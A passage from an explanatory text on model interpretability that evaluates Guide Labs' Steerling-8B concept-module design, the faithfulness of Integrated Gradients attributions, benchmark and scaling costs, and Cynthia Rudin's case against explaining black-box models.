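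Guide Labs reports that the concept module accounts for 88% of the logit's magnitude on average, and 89% after instruction tuning. These figures include the unnamed concepts and add up absolute values, which can hide how much the remainder matters. For example, if the named concepts contribute 5, the unnamed ones −4 and the remainder 1, the module's share is 90%, but removing the remainder would halve the logit from 2 to 1.

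Validity also mattered for changes to the concepts. After the model's first stage of training, Guide Labs tried to steer it by adding a concept's vector to its earlier layers. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the vector was added, because the model had not been trained on such changes. The company then trained it on them. In a comparison of two otherwise identical short runs, this training raised the average quality of the steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the presence of the intended concept from 1.21 to 1.24.

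### How well the input scores work

For input tokens, Steerling uses Integrated Gradients with the mask symbol as the baseline. Both ends of the path occur in training, but the points between them are blends of a mask and a word, which never occur in text. Integrated Gradients also doesn't guarantee that a token's attribution equals the effect of masking it. In the earlier example of $x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero, each feature got 1/2, although removing either one lowers the output by 1. Someone who only wants to know the effect of masking one token can run the model with that token masked.

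The paper's four interpretability measures are the accuracy of the concept labels, the separation of named from unnamed concepts, the module's share of the logit, and the match between concept names and the words they promote. None of them compares the input scores with the effects of masking or with the scores a post-processing method gives for an ordinary model, so they don't show that the design makes input attributions more faithful.

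*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), also from Guide Labs, checked whether Steerling's Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in the logit. With a baseline of zeros instead of the mask symbol, the sums missed that change by 18% for the base model after 256 gradient steps. For the instruction-tuned model, they missed by 13% after 2,048 steps. Even when theory guarantees completeness, achieving it in a large model can take a lot of computation.

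A ranking can still be useful when the sums are inexact. Nguyen also tested OLMoE, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks changes abruptly as the input moves away from the baseline, and the sums were typically off by about half or more. Yet the rankings beat random ones for 91% of the generated tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. The size of a sum's error had little connection with how well the ranking did.

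With generated text, one also has to decide which tokens can receive a score. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", it can use both the English word "black" and the French words it has already written to predict "noir". On short factual questions, Nguyen found that 29% of OLMoE's attribution went to words the model had generated itself and 25% to the question. The question also shaped those generated words, and this indirect influence is not counted in the 25%. Holding the generated words fixed and scoring only the prompt changed about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens.

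### What the design costs

Guide Labs compared Steerling with open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table shows average benchmark scores, with a different set of benchmarks for each row.

| | Steerling-8B | LLaMA2 7B | DeepSeek 7B | LLaDA 8B | LLaMA3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.6 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 61.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
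| After instruction tuning | 33.6 | 27.9 | 37.4 | 54.7 | 55.4 | 51.7 |

The base model was about 6 points below the average of these five models, and the tuned model was about 12 points below. The models differ in data and compute as well as in design, so the gap doesn't measure how much interpretability reduces performance. All five are far behind the best models of 2026.

A better comparison is between smaller models trained with and without the concept module, on the same data and across a thousandfold range of compute. Guide Labs concludes that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with scale, and that all four interpretability measures also improve with scale. The module's burden shrinks partly because it makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling's.

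These results are good evidence against a penalty that grows quickly with scale, at least in this range, but weaker evidence about much larger models. For the standard left-to-right language models, the fitted curves imply that unlimited scale would bring the loss down to 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it. There is no obvious reason for the module to help that much. More likely, the oversized module held back the smallest models and made the later improvement look steeper than it was. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.6 for the models with the module.

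### Should anyone explain a black box?

Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for avoiding the problem altogether in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues for using interpretable models, by which she means models that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points system.

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. An explanation may also give similar outputs to the model while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that race helped a simple model predict the scores, but COMPAS itself might have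 depended only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

Rudin also disputes that black boxes are needed for accuracy. On data with meaningful features, such as criminal records, simple models often do as well as complex ones. A few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She therefore proposes that nobody use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well.

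The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against maps that describe a substitute model and weaker against answers to narrow questions. For example, a statement that masking a certain word lowers the logit by 1.8 can be completely correct without reproducing the whole model. The agreement condition requires claims of this kind, with a stated error.

The argument about accuracy is convincing for small tables of data, where developers can train both kinds of model and compare them. For images and text, nobody has a short list of rules that competes with a neural network. The designs in this section are a compromise that doesn't meet Rudin's standard. In Steerling, the concept module explains the last step, from the internal state to the logits, but the network that computes the internal state remains opaque. Guide Labs says it does not claim to make the whole model understandable.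 Interpretable designs also need testing. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite several studies in which models built around concepts or typical examples gave unfaithful explanations.

Cost is another objection. Guide Labs had to label more than a trillion tokens with concepts and train a new model from scratch, which few organisations could afford. FaCT and masked fine-tuning are much cheaper, but FaCT has to start from a B-cos network.

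None of this helps an auditor who has to explain a model already in use. If a bank has turned down an applicant, a new interpretable model can't show why the old one rejected them, even if it would have made the same decision. Choosing an interpretable model from the start, as Rudin might recommend, is a good rule for future purchases but doesn't explain that rejection to the applicant. The auditor has to work with the original model, changing its inputs where possible and using post-processed maps mainly to decide which changes to try.
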